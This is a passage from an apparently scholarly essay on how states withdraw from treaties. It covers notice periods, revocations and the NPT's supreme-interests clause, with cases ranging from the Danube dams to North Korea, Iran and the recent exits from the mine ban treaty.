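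The International Court of Justice tested these grounds in its Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment of 25 September 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, with the main works at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary came under strong public pressure over the environmental effects and stopped work in 1989. Czechoslovakia then began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty.

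The treaty had no termination clause. The Court found no sign that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal, and noted that they had set up a lasting system of joint investment and operation. Hungary therefore had to rely on one of the Convention's other grounds for termination, which the Court treated as largely reflecting customary international law.

Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally because communism had collapsed, the project had become less profitable, and knowledge of the environment had advanced. The Court answered that the political system of 1977 had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and that the fall in profitability had not radically transformed their obligations. It did not consider the new environmental knowledge wholly unforeseen, since the treaty had provisions for taking it into account. It added that this plea could succeed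 only in exceptional cases.

Hungary also relied on material breach. The Court agreed that Czechoslovakia had violated the treaty by diverting the Danube, but the diversion happened in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Building the works that made it possible was not yet a breach. Hungary had also helped cause the situation by abandoning its own part of the project.

The Court rejected Hungary's remaining grounds. It held that the treaty was still in force even though both sides had broken it, and told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over how to carry out the treaty's aims. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

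## Notice periods

When Hungary tried to end the Danube dams treaty in 1992, it gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice. Most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months. This delay discourages opportunistic exits and gives the remaining members time to adjust. It also lets both sides bargain over terms on which the departing state might stay, and lets that state change its mind.

### Time to adjust: the mine and cluster munition treaties

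The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines designed to be set off by a person. Under Article 20, a state that wants to withdraw must send notice, with a full explanation, to the depositary, all the other parties and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice, unless the state is then at war.

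No state had used this clause before 2025. Then five countries bordering Russia gave notice in less than eight weeks. The depositary's record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, gives these dates:

| State | Notice received | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
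| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The mine-clearance charity MAG marked the three Baltic exits on the day they took effect, with Finland and Poland due to follow.

The duty to explain proved easy to meet. Estonia's notice, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cites "the deteriorated security situation" as the reason, with a diplomatic note attached. In eight paragraphs reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland argued that hostile states could exploit the military imbalance created by its own restraint, and promised to keep supporting mine clearance and victims abroad. The treaty gives no one the power to reject an explanation as inadequate, and Helfer remarks that states easily satisfy such requirements wherever they exist.

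The other members had little to adjust in those six months. A member in Africa or Latin America does not have to redesign its defences because Estonia may lay mines. The treaty's annual meeting fell within the notice period, and Estonia defended its decision there in a statement, *Universalizing the Convention* (2025). Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that numerous members expressed regret and called on the five withdrawing states to reverse course. None of the three Baltic states reversed course. Russia, which has never joined the treaty, had the most reason to adjust. Because the notice was public, it knew half a year in advance when its neighbours would be free to acquire mines, and a state under threat will want to keep that warning short.

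The other members of the treaty also had warning before the formal notices. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states publicly recommended leaving on 18 March 2025, more than three months before the first notices, and the parliaments then had to vote. This gave the other members over nine months to prepare for the Baltic exits. When a democracy debates its treaties openly, its partners get more warning than the six-month notice period alone would give them, so the period matters more where one leader can suddenly decide to withdraw.

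Lithuania had already used the same procedure to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. That treaty has the same six-month notice period, the same duty to explain the withdrawal and the same rule for states at war. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. The joint recommendation on mines came twelve days later. The other four countries had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so none of them followed Lithuania out of it. But its exit showed that a European Union member could leave a humanitarian weapons ban lawfully and on schedule, and the notice period produced no concession or change of mind.

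A notice period is more useful to the remaining parties when they depend on what the departing state does or pays. During that period, parties to a fishing treaty can reallocate the departing state's quota, and an organisation can cut its budget. The Mine Ban Treaty involves few such exchanges, and its members mainly object that withdrawals weaken a shared rule, a problem that longer notice would not solve.

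### Leaving in wartime

Under Article 20 of the mine treaty, if the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule. Without the extension, a member could keep the ban in peacetime, when it had no use for mines, and drop it six months into a war.

Ukraine, a party to the Ottawa Convention since 2005, could have given notice of withdrawal in 2025, but the withdrawal would not have taken effect while Russia's invasion continued. It announced a suspension instead. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, parliament passed a law on 15 July and the president signed it the same day. The depositary received Ukraine's notification on 18 July, which dated the suspension from 17 July and cited the Vienna Convention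 without naming an article (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). The Ukrainian law cites Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

Ukraine's argument has some basis, because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty on the same ground on which it could withdraw. A full-scale invasion by a neighbour that lays vast numbers of mines is also a far greater change than the fall in profits that Hungary pleaded over the Danube dams. But Article 62 applies only to a change that the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of the mine treaty plainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule for members that want to leave during one. Members also promise in Article 1 of the mine treaty "never under any circumstances" to use mines. And the Vienna Convention normally requires a state to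 notify the other parties of such a claim and wait three months before acting on it, except in cases of special urgency. Ukraine did not wait, so it would have to rely on that exception.

Norwegian People's Aid reports that Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* adds that the meeting addressed Ukraine as a state party. The parties' shared reading of their treaty carries weight in interpreting it, even though the meeting is not a court, and that reading agrees with the text. The better view is that Ukraine remains bound.

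It is less clear that the extension worked, since a wartime bar on withdrawal can keep a state in a treaty without making it comply. Ukraine remained a member, but its government declared that it would no longer carry out the treaty. Ukraine was in breach even before that declaration. The meeting's *Final report* (2025) lists Ukraine and Greece as the two members that had not met their duty to destroy their stockpiles.

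The bar may also push other states to leave sooner. A country that fears invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, because it cannot lawfully leave once the war starts. Poland did not give this as a reason, and the five governments might have left anyway. But the incentive still exists, so a drafter who adds a wartime extension should expect some members to leave before a crisis.

### Time to bargain: the Open Skies Treaty

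The 1992 Open Skies Treaty allows its members, most of them in Europe, to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. A member may leave on six months' notice and, unusually for an arms control treaty, does not have to give reasons. The two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, must convene a conference of all the parties 30 to 60 days after they receive the notice, to consider how the withdrawal will affect the treaty.

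The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020. It complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres, and had refused flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia denied any violation and had complaints of its own. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, so the notice was also a conditional threat.

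The conference met online on 6 July. It could discuss the withdrawal but had no power to delay it or to order Russia to change its practice. Several European governments shared the American complaints but wanted the treaty to survive. Russia did not lift its restrictions, and the United States left on 22 November.

Russia then bargained with the remaining members before giving notice. It asked them to guarantee that they would not pass photographs of Russia to the United States and would still allow flights over American bases in Europe, but they did not give the assurances it wanted. In January 2021 Russia announced that it was preparing to leave, and in May the new American administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. Russia gave notice on 18 June. A second conference met on 20 July but was no more successful than the first, and Russia left on 18 December.

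Neither notice period under the Open Skies Treaty produced a deal, although the treaty provided a forum and a timetable for one. The American threat put pressure on the wrong countries. The United States has excellent reconnaissance satellites and could manage without the flights, but many of its allies could not. Its exit therefore hurt the allies, who could not grant what it wanted, while Russia lost its flights over America but kept those over Europe. The United States had more leverage over the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, which needed its money. A notice period gives the parties time to bargain, but the leaving state needs to provide something that the other side would make concessions to keep.

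Six months may also be too short for a dispute of this kind. Russia had reason to wait for the American election on 3 November, which left less than three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The winner, Joe Biden, had criticised the withdrawal but did not take office until January. If the notice period had been twelve months, he could have revoked the notice by letter. Instead, he would have had to rejoin, possibly with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. His administration's decision in May makes it doubtful that he would have stayed for long, but staying in a treaty is politically much easier than joining one. Congress had tried to lengthen the process with a 2019 law that required the administration to inform it 120 days before giving notice, but the Trump administration treated the law as unconstitutional and ignored it.

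### Time to change one's mind

Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke a withdrawal notice without anyone's permission before it takes effect. This makes bargaining possible, because the other members would have no reason to offer concessions to a state that could not stay.

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, has the best record of revoked notices. Of the first five members to give the required year's notice, Burundi and the Philippines let it run out and left. The other three stayed:

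| State | Notice | Revocation | Time used | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | 7 March 2017 | Four and a half months | A court ruled the notice unconstitutional |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | 10 February 2017 | Three months | A new president took office |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | 29 May 2026 | Nearly twelve months | A new government took office |

South Africa's government gave notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) without Parliament's approval, and the country's High Court ruled against it. According to Helfer, if the government had defied the ruling, South Africa would have ceased to be a member in October 2017, but its own law implementing the ICC's treaty would have stayed in force. Its legal position would then have differed under international and domestic law. The notice period left enough time to prevent this.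 In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh gave notice three weeks before an election that he lost, and his successor, Adama Barrow, cancelled the notice.

Hungary came within four days of leaving the International Criminal Court. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted to arrest. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June, and the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025) set the exit for 2 June 2026. On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, who, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Road Back to the Rule of Law Runs Through the ICC* (2026), had campaigned on restoring the rule of law and ties with the European Union. The EU requires candidate countries to belong to the court. The day after the election, Magyar announced that Hungary would stay.

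Hungary's parliament voted in late May to remain in the International Criminal Court, by 133 to 37 with five abstentions, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*. Euronews' *Hungarian lawmakers vote to reverse exit from ICC initiated by Orban* (2026) reports that opponents called the court a political tool and that one of them, István Apáti, proposed a rival body led by Hungary. The depositary recorded the revocation of Hungary's withdrawal on 29 May in a short United Nations notice, *Hungary* (2026).

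A court overruled South Africa's government, and voters replaced those of Hungary and The Gambia. Other members did not persuade any of the three to change course. Whether such an event comes in time to stop a withdrawal depends on the length of the notice period. With six months' notice, Hungary would have left on 2 December 2025, four months before its election. With three months, as in the NPT, South Africa would have left before its court ruled, and The Gambia would have had no days to spare.

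If a country votes every four years and its government gives notice at a random moment, a twelve-month notice period has a one in four chance of including an election. The chance is one in eight for a six-month period and one in sixteen for a three-month period. A government that wants its exit to last can lower this chance by giving notice soon after it wins office. Orbán, by contrast, gave notice with less than a year of his term left.

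The Treaty on European Union has no rule on revoking a notice of withdrawal. In 2018 Andy Wightman and other Scottish politicians asked in court whether the United Kingdom could revoke its notice. On 10 December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the country could do so unilaterally until an exit agreement came into force or the two-year notice period, including any extension, ended. It had to decide this through its own constitutional procedure, and the revocation had to be unequivocal and unconditional.

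The Council and Commission of the EU had accepted that a state could revoke its notice, but only if all the other members agreed. They feared that a state might abuse the right by giving notice, cancelling it just before the two years ended and then giving notice again, which would let it negotiate without a deadline. The Court answered that Article 50 refers to notifying an "intention" to withdraw, and that an intention can change. It reasoned that if the other members had to consent, they could force out a state that wished to remain. The Court also cited Article 68 of the Vienna Convention in support.

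The Court's reasoning is persuasive on the right to stay but only partly addresses the fear of abuse. A state that must revoke its notice unconditionally cannot demand better terms for staying, but it could give notice again a year later. Requiring the other members' consent to a revocation also carries a risk, because they could demand concessions in return. The United Kingdom never revoked its notice. It obtained three extensions and left on 31 January 2020, 34 months after giving notice.

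### When a leaver stops cooperating at once

Each of these uses of notice depends on the departing state continuing to act as a member, which it may not do. In March 2018 President Rodrigo Duterte declared that the Philippines was leaving the International Criminal Court with immediate effect, although under the treaty it remained a member for another year. The United States stopped paying the WHO well before its year of notice ended.

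Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2025) points out that Hungary had to carry out the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants until its withdrawal took effect. It had already failed to arrest Netanyahu in April 2025, two months before it gave notice of withdrawal. The court's judges ruled in July that this was a breach, but Hungary suffered no serious penalty.

The campaign group NPWJ (2026) welcomed Hungary's decision to leave, having argued that a state that will not arrest fugitives should not enjoy the privileges of membership. On this view, a long notice period only prolongs the pretence that such a state is a committed member.

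All five states leaving the mine treaty, however, sent delegations to its meeting in December 2025, during their notice periods. The list of participants does not include Ukraine, which had claimed to suspend the treaty without giving notice. Attending a meeting takes little effort and does not prove that a state is meeting its other duties. But a government that wants its exit to look orderly has a reason to keep to the rules for six more months, especially if it has no immediate plan to break them.

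The objection is strongest where partners need the departing state to keep performing while they adjust. If it stops paying or admitting inspectors on the first day of the notice period, they get a warning but not the transition the clause was meant to provide. They still have some legal protection, because the conduct is a breach and the state remains responsible for it after leaving. The objection is much weaker where the purpose of notice is to give a state time to reconsider. Hungary was openly defying the court when it gave notice, but a year later its new government could still restore the country's standing with a single letter because Hungary had never legally left.

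## The "supreme interests" clause in arms control treaties

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The notice period for withdrawal is one of the shortest of any major treaty, but Article X.1 adds a test that most withdrawal clauses lack: a party may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

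Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. The conventions banning biological and chemical weapons have nearly identical ones, as do some proposed agreements on AI. No state has left either convention, and only North Korea claims to have left the NPT.

### From the test ban to the NPT

The wording dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which outlawed all nuclear tests except those underground. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, give the recollections of an American and a Soviet negotiator of the NPT. The British and American delegations came to Moscow in 1963 with a draft that listed specific grounds for leaving, including a breach by another party or a threatening nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty. The draft also let a state that wanted to leave call a conference to assess the situation.

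The Americans were thinking of China, which they did not expect to join the treaty. Some senators might have refused to ratify it unless the United States could resume tests if China began testing. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought any state could drop obligations that threatened its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The two sides settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one.

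The United States and the Soviet Union reused this text in their 1967 draft of the NPT. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compare the two treaties and find two substantive additions in the NPT. A departing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and its notice must state the events it relies on.

The non-nuclear states then tried to change the draft, some to make withdrawal easier and others to make it harder. West Germany and Italy feared that NATO might dissolve and did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. The withdrawal clause and an initial term of 25 years were both partly concessions to them. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if a member broke the treaty or an outside state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to count as a ground for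 withdrawal, and Nigeria proposed adding a state's refusal to join, if that upset the balance of power in a region. None of these proposals changed the clause.

### The clause phrase by phrase

Article X.1 begins with a party's right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The Soviet Union had argued that states always had this right and needed no clause, and it worried that writing one might imply the opposite. The Americans insisted on a clause to secure Senate ratification, and the opening words satisfied both governments.

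A party may withdraw "if it decides" that the necessary events have occurred, and it must report the events "it regards as" having jeopardised its interests. Both phrases leave the judgement to the departing state. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, also concluded that the decision belongs entirely to that state.

The negotiators deliberately left "extraordinary events" undefined. American officials gave a violation by another party as the main example, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk added the end of NATO and the outbreak of war. The events must already "have jeopardized" the state's interests. Brazil proposed an amendment to include circumstances that might arise and affect those interests, but it failed. A government therefore has to point to something that has happened, although the harm it fears may still be to come.

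The required link to the treaty's subject matter looks like the firmest limit, since it would exclude a trade dispute, for example. But the Americans seem to have read it loosely. Rusk's examples included the end of an alliance and a conventional war, and neither is in itself about the spread of nuclear weapons.

The three-month notice period came from the 1963 treaty, and Nielsen and Simpson find no notable objection to it. The Security Council's role was more controversial. Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties, and that some of its members might not belong to the NPT. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss anything that could affect international security. The Soviet delegate added that the Council could do its work better if the departing state explained its reasons. Romania tried unsuccessfully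 to remove the statement of reasons.

According to Nielsen and Simpson, the negotiators were mainly thinking of states that withdraw because another member has broken the treaty or a non-member has done something threatening. They gave little thought to unprovoked withdrawal. The first state to use the clause did so after inspectors had found signs that it was breaking the rules.

### North Korea's two notices

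North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. It put off its inspection agreement with the IAEA until 1992. Inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, a bomb fuel, than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It cited Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the inspectors' alleged bias. Bunn and Rhinelander recount in *NPT Withdrawal* that most members of the Security Council were ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China objected. In May the Council merely called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused.

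Direct talks with the United States had more effect. On 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The talks led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production and stayed in the NPT. The United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors and assurances against nuclear attack. Here, unlike under the Open Skies Treaty, the notice period led to a bargain, because each side could offer something the other wanted.

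The arrangement broke down in late 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied making the admission and expelled the inspectors around the turn of the year. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that all but one day of the three months' notice had already passed in 1993. In its letter to the other parties, it complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was preparing a pre-emptive strike. It also denied that it intended to make nuclear weapons.

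North Korea's claim that it needed only one more day to withdraw in 2003 is hard to accept. The NPT has no procedure for suspending a notice of withdrawal, and the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new three-month notice in 2003. If it could instead suspend the notice, it was free to leave on one day's notice for nearly ten years. Any other party could do the same by giving notice once and suspending it just before it took effect, which would make the three-month period pointless.

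The dispute about timing lost much of its practical importance after three months. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, reported a general view that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the January announcement. The IAEA's board had referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February. China and Russia opposed any action, the Council was deeply divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, and its president told reporters the members had "expressed their concern".

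The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Resolution 1718, which imposed them, also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. This wording leaves open whether the withdrawal was valid.

North Korea's status under the NPT is still unsettled. Ford, a former American official, recalls in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the chair at NPT meetings kept the country's name plate behind the desk to avoid implying either that it was a member or that it was not. Wan (2026), writing after the 2026 Review Conference in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counted 190 parties, while the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* gives 191. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid, but Ford is less sure that they ever agreed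 on this.

### Whether anyone can overrule the decision

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that North Korea's reasons failed the test in Article X.1. The military exercises in South Korea were not extraordinary, because they had taken place many times. They also did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own from the country in 1991. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, similarly argued that the Korean state of war and the American nuclear arsenal could not be extraordinary events that justified leaving, because both existed when North Korea joined in 1985.

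On this view, the negotiators required a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and give its reasons so that somebody could judge those reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander go further and conclude that the Council can delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or prohibit it.

Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, reads the same words differently. He stresses that the departing state "decides" and "regards", and that its only duty is to act in good faith, meaning sincerely and without a pretext. On this reading, other states and the Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. In a 2007 working paper, the United States itself accepted that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the grounds that its reasons are frivolous.

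Joyner also relies on Masahiko Asada, a Japanese lawyer, for the view that defects in the notice do not invalidate an exit. A state that ignores the conditions in a withdrawal clause normally remains a party, but Asada argues that the NPT's notice rules are duties rather than conditions. He compares them with the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report such acts, but the acts still count as self-defence. Asada still dates North Korea's exit to 10 April 2003, so he does not accept the claim that one day's notice was enough.

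Joyner has the better reading of the treaty. The negotiators rejected Egypt's attempt to limit the departing state's discretion, and they could have written Council approval into the clause if they had wanted it. But the Council does not need authority from the NPT to act, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it give binding orders to any UN member in response to a threat to peace. It could require a state to keep following the NPT's rules, or to accept inspections, whether or not the state had validly left. Bunn and Rhinelander themselves call the Charter the Council's basic source of authority. Article X.1 gives the Council three months' warning of a withdrawal and a statement to examine.

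Using the Council's power is a political decision that requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. China's opposition was enough to protect North Korea in 1993 and 2003.

### Two American exits

The United States has used almost the same clause to leave two missile treaties it had made with the Soviet Union. Both required six months' notice instead of three.

| Treaty | Notice | Date of effect | Main reason given |
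|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (North Korea, first notice) | 12 March 1993 | Suspended on 11 June 1993 | A military exercise and biased inspectors |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (United States) | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | New missile threats from other states and terrorists |
| NPT (North Korea, second notice) | 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 by its own count, 10 April by the usual one | American hostility |
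| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (United States) | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | A banned Russian missile |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. President Bush said in December 2001 that it kept the United States from developing protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Joyner finds no specific extraordinary event in this explanation, and the restriction Bush complained about was the treaty's original purpose. The formal notice gave more detail, mentioning that hostile states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that several countries were developing long-range missiles. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision to withdraw a mistake, but no state argued that the reasons were legally insufficient.

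The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile had a range of only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of violating the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Europe. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations over the alleged breach and gave notice of withdrawal. NATO supported the American account of the breach. American officials had also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, was free to build such missiles. Less than three weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

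Of these cases, the INF exit comes closest to what the negotiators of the 1960s imagined, which was a state leaving because it believed its partner had broken the treaty. North Korea was itself accused of breaking the treaty it left. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted weapons that the treaty prohibited, and it did not rely on a Russian violation.

### Whether having to explain restrains a state

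A government that must defend its exit before the Security Council and every other member might hesitate if its case is weak. Shaker thought the NPT's additions would discourage hasty withdrawal. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström finds that the duty to explain restrained neither the United States when it left the ABM Treaty nor North Korea when it left the NPT. He considers none of their arguments persuasive and adds that neither country suffered negative consequences.

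That last judgement needs a small correction for the ABM Treaty because, as Bunn and Timerbaev note, the American withdrawal also ended START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Russia's parliament had approved START II on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. But this loss resulted from the link between the two treaties, and would have happened no matter how well the United States had explained its withdrawal.

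The Open Skies Treaty lets its members leave without giving reasons, but the United States and Russia explained their exits at length anyway. Governments seem to want to justify leaving an arms control treaty even when they don't have to, so a formal duty to give reasons may add little. The five states that left the mine treaty had to explain themselves and did so without difficulty.

All these examples are of states that left, which biases the test against the clause. They show only that a government determined to leave can always write a statement justifying its exit. They exclude any government that considered leaving, realised it had no respectable reason and dropped the idea. Evidence of such restraint would have to come from the internal records of governments that stayed.

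The statement may be more useful to the remaining members. Nielsen and Simpson argue that it lets them respond faster and in more detail, because they have specific claims to answer. In 1993, North Korea's partners could see that it objected to the exercises and the inspections, both of which diplomats could discuss.

### Why only one state has left

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has since lost at most one member. Nobody can tell how much the withdrawal clause contributed to this by comparing members with and without it, because every party faces the same clause. There are several other explanations, and the simplest is that most members have never wanted nuclear weapons and benefit from their neighbours' promise not to build them.

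Security guarantees may explain why some of the members most able to build a bomb have stayed in the treaty. Japan and South Korea have advanced nuclear industries and a hostile neighbour, but the United States has promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. Du Preez and Potter predicted in 2003 that both would stay for this reason, and both have, despite North Korea's repeated nuclear tests since 2006. Support for a South Korean bomb has nevertheless grown among some of the country's politicians. Ford wants to discourage withdrawals but concedes that an ally might have a sound reason to leave if its guarantee collapsed and it faced conquest. American protection cannot explain why Egypt or Brazil has remained a party.

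Inspections make a secret weapons programme more likely to be discovered, which should discourage members from starting one. But they also give a state that has already started one a reason to leave the treaty before inspectors learn more. North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal within weeks of the demand for wider access.

It is harder to credit sanctions with preventing withdrawal. The Security Council imposed none on North Korea for more than three years after its second notice, then imposed and tightened them between 2006 and 2017 in response to nuclear and missile tests. Another government might conclude that it would be punished for building a bomb but not for leaving the NPT. The threat of sanctions may still keep some states in the treaty, since few would leave without wanting at least the option of a bomb.

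Finally, the treaty became permanent in 1995, when its original term ran out and the parties extended it indefinitely. Until then, an unhappy member could wait and hope the treaty would lapse, but afterwards the ordinary way out was to withdraw. The extension cannot explain why nobody left in the first 25 years. It may also have added to the discontent, because some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, believe they agreed to it in exchange for disarmament that never came. Ford calls this a misreading of the treaty but considers the feeling sincere.

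The guarantees are the best-supported explanation for why America's allies stayed in the treaty, since these countries had both the means and a motive to leave. A lack of interest in the bomb is probably enough to explain why most other members stayed.

### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and has long threatened to leave. In 2012 a former deputy foreign minister, Sadegh Kharrazi, wrote that Iran would have to reconsider its membership if the West kept denying its right to enrich uranium. The threats became more concrete after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second war on 28 February 2026.

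On 28 March 2026, Iranian member of parliament Malek Shariati announced a fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT. The bill would also repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and support a new pact on civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Shariati quoted the supreme-interests clause, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, and supporters pointed to the attacks on inspected facilities. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that parliament had not met since the war began.

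The NPT's members met in New York a month later, from 27 April to 22 May, for their five-yearly review. Some had hoped to make withdrawal harder. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper that eleven governments submitted during the preparations, lists "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects. Similar proposals had failed at the 2005 conference, when the United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal. Germany had suggested denying the right of withdrawal to a state in breach of the treaty.

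The 2026 conference agreed on no substantive text, including on withdrawal. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised his draft several times but decided not to put it to the members. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), he said a very important reason for the failure was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

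An AFP report in Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), found that the final draft no longer expressed any concern about North Korea's weapons programme. Russia had pushed for this deletion, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia, China and Iran also blocked a purely procedural agreement on how to run future reviews.

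This outcome fits Ford's account of why states will not tighten the rules. Iran wants to keep its own exit open, and he believes that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it is mainly a problem for the United States. Many non-aligned states regard the treaty as unequal and do not want to be locked into it. Ford also accepts the principled objection that changing the terms of exit would be unfair to states that relied on them when they ratified the treaty.

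In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet tied to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Iranian lawmakers responded with another fast-tracked bill to leave the NPT, which state-run Press TV covered on 20 September in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not build nuclear weapons but might leave the treaty.

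Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that the debate in parliament continued into November. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that the bills were ready and that parliament would pass one urgently once the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran had still not given the notice that would start the three-month period.

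Iran would have a stronger case under Article X.1 than North Korea had. Air strikes on inspected nuclear facilities are far more extraordinary than an annual military exercise, and they clearly concern the treaty's subject. One of the attackers, Israel, has never joined the NPT, and the negotiators had threatening acts by states outside the treaty in mind. But the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. Iran's opponents could therefore argue that its stated reasons were a pretext for escaping inspection. The Security Council would receive those reasons, but Russia and China, which both voted against the referral in September, could veto any action in response.

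## Lock-in periods and fixed exit dates

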